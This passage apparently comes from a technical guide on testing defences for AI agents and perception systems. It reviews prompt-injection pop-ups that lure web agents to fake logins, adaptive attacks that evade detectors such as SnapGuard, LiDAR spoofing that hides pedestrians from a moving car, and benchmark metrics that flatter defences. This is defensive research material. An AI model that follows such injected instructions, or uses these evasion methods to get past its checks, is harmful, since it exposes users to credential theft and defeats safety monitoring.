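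Nikolić and colleagues planted attacks, none of which succeeded. On ten purpose-built websites, the agents completed about as many tasks as before, but the typical cost per task rose by 5% to 84%. On GitLab, a site for software projects, they failed at tasks that required free text, such as describing the feature a user had requested. Letting the second model return text restored their performance, but a person had to approve the text each time.

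The guarantee depends on an honest site owner and correct labels for all untrusted content. When a language model produced the labels, it missed none of the types of untrusted content on Reddit, but about 7% on Booking.com and 11% on GitLab. The attacker can also make the isolated model give a false answer in the permitted form. If the agent asks which of several software projects is the official one, the model may choose the attacker's. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about each candidate separately and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering, which is a consistency check. They do not cover attacks that aim only to block the agent's work.

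*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes limiting the agent's actions. The language model can only propose an action from a fixed list. A separate program, which contains no language model, uses written rules to allow or refuse the action, and another program carries out allowed actions. For example, a rule might forbid the agent to open confidential files right after reading an outside document, unless the user confirms. The same rules still apply if a hidden instruction changes what the model proposes.

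Some researchers argue that training a model to resist attacks can't guarantee security, because the model receives trusted and untrusted text in the same stream and an attacker can imitate the trusted text. They consider a detector that stops 95% of attacks inadequate if one successful attack can leak a password.

Their paper presents no experiments. It sets targets, such as wrongly blocking fewer than 5% of legitimate actions, without showing that a working system can meet them. Bhattarai and Vu accept that the rules are hard to write and will sometimes block legitimate work. The rules also don't prevent harm through permitted actions. If the agent may pay invoices, it will still pay a false invoice that satisfies every rule. Comparing the invoice's account number with an independent record therefore remains useful.

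Masking is harder to apply to a car, which can't ignore everything on the road that it doesn't control. Limits on actions are easier to apply. Waymo describes a separate onboard system that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block a dangerous one. But if this system relies on the same false sensor data as the planner, it may approve a path into an obstacle that neither detects.

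### Legal duties

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust against errors and attempts to manipulate them. Where appropriate, developers must include measures against inputs designed to make a model make mistakes. The article mentions technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness, but doesn't require a second sensor or a cross-channel check. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to stop it safely.

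As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to 2 December 2027 at the latest and the second to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A builder should check the Act's amended text for the dates in force.

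Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. Regulation 2022/1426 requires fully automated vehicles to have a fallback manoeuvre that brings them to a safe stop when they can't continue their journey.

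## Testing a check against an informed attacker

A check that catches every attack in a published collection may still miss the first attack designed to evade it. A test should therefore end with attacks by someone who has studied the check. The steps below go in order because each depends on the one before it.

1. State what the attacker can do. The access table shows which channels the attacker can alter. The builder also has to decide what the attacker knows about the check and how many attempts to allow.
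2. Measure false alarms on ordinary data from the place where the agent will work, then fix the threshold. Adjusting it later to suit the attacks would make the results look better than they are.
3. Run known single-channel attacks. This is a cheap way to find faults, but a good result proves little.
4. Let someone who knows the check attack one channel, with feedback after each attempt.
5. Let the same attacker alter both channels. Run each half of the attack alone as well, to find out whether the second channel contributed anything.
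6. Run the complete agent, including its response to alarms, and record what it finally does, both under attack and on ordinary tasks.

### When the pop-ups changed

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) say in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* that tests of web-agent defences usually stop at the third step. Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, also covers the fourth. The attacker controls a pop-up on an otherwise legitimate page and the page that the pop-up's button opens, but not the user's task, the agent or the defence.

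Pop-ups in older tests openly displayed the harmful request. The new ones look routine. One, for example, shows "Your session has expired" above a "Sign in" button. The button leads to a fake login page, a request for permissions or a harmful download, and its destination appears only in the page's code. Combining ten websites, six pop-ups and three kinds of harm gives 180 pages for each of two types of agent. Computer-use agents receive only a screenshot, while browser-use agents also receive a list of the page's buttons and links.

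Zhang and colleagues first ran a fixed version of each page, then gave a language model a description of the defence and let it revise the pop-up's wording and the page's background. The model had up to ten tries per page, counting the original, and received the defence's response after each. The table shows how often browser-use agents completed the harmful step, such as typing into the false login form, before any alarm.

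| Defence | What it uses | Older pop-ups | New pop-ups, fixed | New pop-ups, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.1% | 89.3% | – |
| WARD-2B | Task, screenshot and page code | 0% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot | 0% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction | Task, screenshot and proposed action | 0% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| In-Context Defense | Examples of caution in the agent's prompt | 36.3% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

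WARD-2B looks perfect on the older pop-ups, but its protection almost disappeared on the new ones even before anyone had adapted an attack to it. Adapting the attack added only five percentage points. A detector's score on old attacks measures only how well it handles attacks of that kind, and an attacker can use a different kind.

SnapGuard failed because the attacker adapted. Nearly all its alarms on the fixed pages came from its measure of image detail, which uniform borders in the browser screenshots had pushed below the alarm threshold. The attacker received those measurements as feedback and could change the background, so it probably didn't need a more convincing pop-up to get past the check.

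Averaged across all the defences, the adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on both types of agent. That average mostly reflects defences that had hardly reduced the success of the fixed attacks either. Pages that had succeeded against the original agent also succeeded 84% to 95% of the time, on average, against two agents built on other models with the same defences, so an attacker can develop an attack on one agent and use it against another.

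These agents ran on open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, so the rates may differ for the strongest commercial agents. Ten tries is also a small number, and an attacker who made more might do better.

None of these defences is strictly a cross-channel check. WARD-2B receives both the screenshot and the code, but it classifies the page instead of testing whether the two agree. A simple comparison might not have helped, because screenshots of legitimate pages don't normally show the address behind a link either.

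### Attacks stopped and tasks stopped

In this benchmark, an alarm ends the run, so a defence that raised an alarm on every page would get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested two harmless pages from each website, one clean and one with an ordinary cookie banner, three times each. DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of the 60 browser-use runs. It had reduced the attack success rate from 89% to 70%, which is too small a reduction to justify interrupting most harmless visits.

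The other detectors raised no alarms in these 60 runs. Even if the runs were all independent, that result would be compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 5%, and the runs covered only 20 different pages.

The same trade-off appeared when Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The success rate of the fixed attacks fell to zero, but false alarms on pop-ups with the same design and a legitimate notice rose from 1.1% to 76.7% for browser-use agents and to 38.9% for computer-use agents. The retrained detector had apparently learned to recognise pop-ups more than deception. The zero success rate is also a result from the third step, because the attacks were not adapted again after the retraining.

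### What a certificate guarantees

A test can show only that particular attacks failed. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no attack up to a stated size can change the result, whatever the attacker knows. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first such defence for models that combine several channels.

In one test of MMCert, a model judges a speaker's emotion from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames. MMCert picks 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames at random and runs the model on those alone. It repeats this 100 times and gives the most common answer.

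Someone who alters a few frames affects only the samples that include them. Let *q* be the share of possible samples that contain no altered frame. The attacker can then take at most 1 − q of the votes from the leading answer and give them to the runner-up, so the answer can't change if

leading share − runner-up share ≥ 2 × (1 − q)

If the attacker alters 8 frames in each channel, about 61% of the possible samples avoid all of them, so the leading answer needs a lead of about 78 percentage points. MMCert could then guarantee a correct answer for more than 40% of the test clips. With 10 altered frames in each channel, the share of samples that avoid them falls to about 54%, and the required lead rises to about 93 points. A hundred samples are too few to establish such a lead, even if they all give the same answer, and MMCert could not guarantee a correct answer for any of the clips.

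MMCert's guarantee is stronger than any test result because it covers coordinated attacks by someone with full knowledge of the model. But it covers only tiny changes. Eight audio frames are about one in 10,000, and dubbing in a different voice alters nearly all of them. Nothing is proven about changes above the limit, so those attacks may fail or succeed. The guarantee also applies only to the model's answer, not to raising an alarm. If an actor fakes an emotion on camera, MMCert may consistently give the wrong answer.

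### From pasted pixels to a moving car

For physical attacks, it also matters how the test delivered the false signal to the sensor. Inserting the signal digitally into recorded data, as *Cross-Modal Phantom* does, skips the work of producing it physically. A simulator adds the vehicle's response but only imitates its sensors. A test on a stationary sensor uses real hardware, but the attacker doesn't have to track a moving target. Only a test on a moving vehicle combines physical signal production, real sensors, tracking and the vehicle's response.

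An attack described as "physical" may have been tested only in simulation. In their survey of embodied AI, Li and colleagues class several attacks on cameras as physical but list only a simulator, such as CARLA, as the test setting.

LiDAR spoofing shows how much the test setting can matter. Earlier physical tests used a LiDAR that was stationary or moving at no more than 5 kilometres per hour, with the attacker at most 15 metres away, so it was reasonable to doubt that the attack would work on a real road. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The attacker used a laser device beside a straight, flat private road, started the attack when the car was about 110 metres away, and tried to erase a pedestrian from the car's LiDAR data.

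The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian when the attacked car was travelling at 60 kilometres per hour. The second LiDAR faced a different attack, designed to get past a feature that helps it recognise its own laser pulses.

| Distance to pedestrian | First LiDAR, no attack | First LiDAR, attack | Second LiDAR, no attack | Second LiDAR, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
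| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The attack on the first LiDAR still worked at driving speed. It hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at that speed, not counting reaction time. Against the second LiDAR, the attack made a clear difference only beyond 30 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian just as often without an attack, so the 50% success rate there is not evidence that the attack worked. In the last row, the software did better under attack, but the figures come from only four drives at each speed.

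Sato and colleagues also injected a false wall at 60 kilometres per hour, but only into an older LiDAR with a predictable scanning pattern. That attack fails on newer models that vary their timing.

A person drove the car in the high-speed tests. When Autoware's software drove a small test vehicle at 5 kilometres per hour, it hit an inflatable car that the attack had hidden. In a separate test at up to 15 kilometres per hour, it stopped for a false wall. Its obstacle detection used LiDAR alone. Sato and colleagues doubt that current sensor fusion is a sufficient defence, but they didn't test it, so the study doesn't show whether comparing the LiDAR with a camera would have exposed the missing pedestrian. Builders still have reason not to assume in the first step that a car's speed protects its LiDAR.

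### Rates per frame and rates per event

Real products can also be harder to attack than the models researchers study. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models against published attacks that hide traffic signs from cameras. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 never worked and two worked every time, both against one car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks designed on one model and used against another.

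Part of the explanation may be memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign for at least a minute after it had disappeared, and cleared it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To create a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If the car has *m* independent chances and the attack succeeds at each with probability *f*, then

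chance of hiding a sign = fᵐ

chance of creating a sign = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, hiding works 3% of the time and creating works 97% of the time, so the per-frame average describes neither. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to measurements at different distances, one hiding attack with a per-frame average of 56.8% had an estimated success rate of 6.6% per sign.

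A check's own rates change in the same way. Suppose a check catches 30% of manipulated frames, raises a false alarm on 1% of genuine frames, and makes ten independent comparisons as a car passes an object. It will catch 97% of manipulated objects but raise a false alarm for about 10% of genuine ones. Neighbouring frames are rarely independent, so the builder should measure both rates over whole encounters instead of calculating them from the per-frame rates.

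### Other figures that mislead

A useful check and a useless one can have the same AUROC. Suppose one score ranks 90% of manipulated inputs above every untampered input and the remaining 10% below all of them. Its AUROC is 0.9, and it can catch 90% of attacks without a false alarm. Another score ranks every manipulated input above 90% of the untampered ones but below the other 10%. Its AUROC is also 0.9, but it can't catch any attacks without a false alarm rate of at least 10%. Evidence that a check works therefore needs to include its detection rate and false alarm rate at a single threshold, chosen before the attacks.

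A narrow definition of attack success can make an agent look safer than it is. *MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) inserted false alerts into the screenshots and other images that agents receive. On desktop tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose to click the attacker's target in 42.6% of cases. In another 36.4%, it accepted the false instruction or abandoned the user's task but didn't hit the target. The usual attack success rate counts an agent as safe if it obeys the attacker but clicks in the wrong place.

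A broad definition has the opposite effect. On the older pop-ups in the web-agent comparison, the undefended browser-use agent tried to follow the attacker in 98.8% of runs but completed the harmful task in 35.1%. Most of the failures involved deleting or editing a file in several steps, which the agent could rarely do. Those failures should not be credited to a defence, and a more capable agent might not fail, so every test needs a run without the defence.

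For vehicles, the final measure is what the car does. Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey of vehicle attacks that a false object too far away to cause hard braking by itself can still cause it if the software predicts that the object will move into the car's path. A test that only counts detected objects would miss this effect.

### Questions for a published claim

The same points can serve as questions about any published result. The table applies them to FlowGuard, the check for vision-language models by Yeon and colleagues.

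| Question | Answer for FlowGuard |
|---|---|
| Which channels could the attacker alter, and what did the attacker know? | The text, the picture or both. In one test, the attacker had full knowledge of the check. |
| Did the ordinary data come from the place of use? | Not for an agent. Yeon and colleagues used photographs with questions, including blurred photographs and harmless questions that sound sensitive. |
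| Did the researchers set the threshold without using attacks? | Yes. They trained the detector on ordinary inputs and kept its default threshold. |
| Did an informed attacker try to make both channels agree? | Only in part. One attacker imitated normal scores and another made the channels agree, but neither did both. |
| How did the manipulation reach the system? | As digital files, which is realistic for a chatbot but not for a camera. |
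| What happened to attacks and to ordinary tasks? | Attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell by less than 3 percentage points. The tests measured answers, not an agent's actions. |
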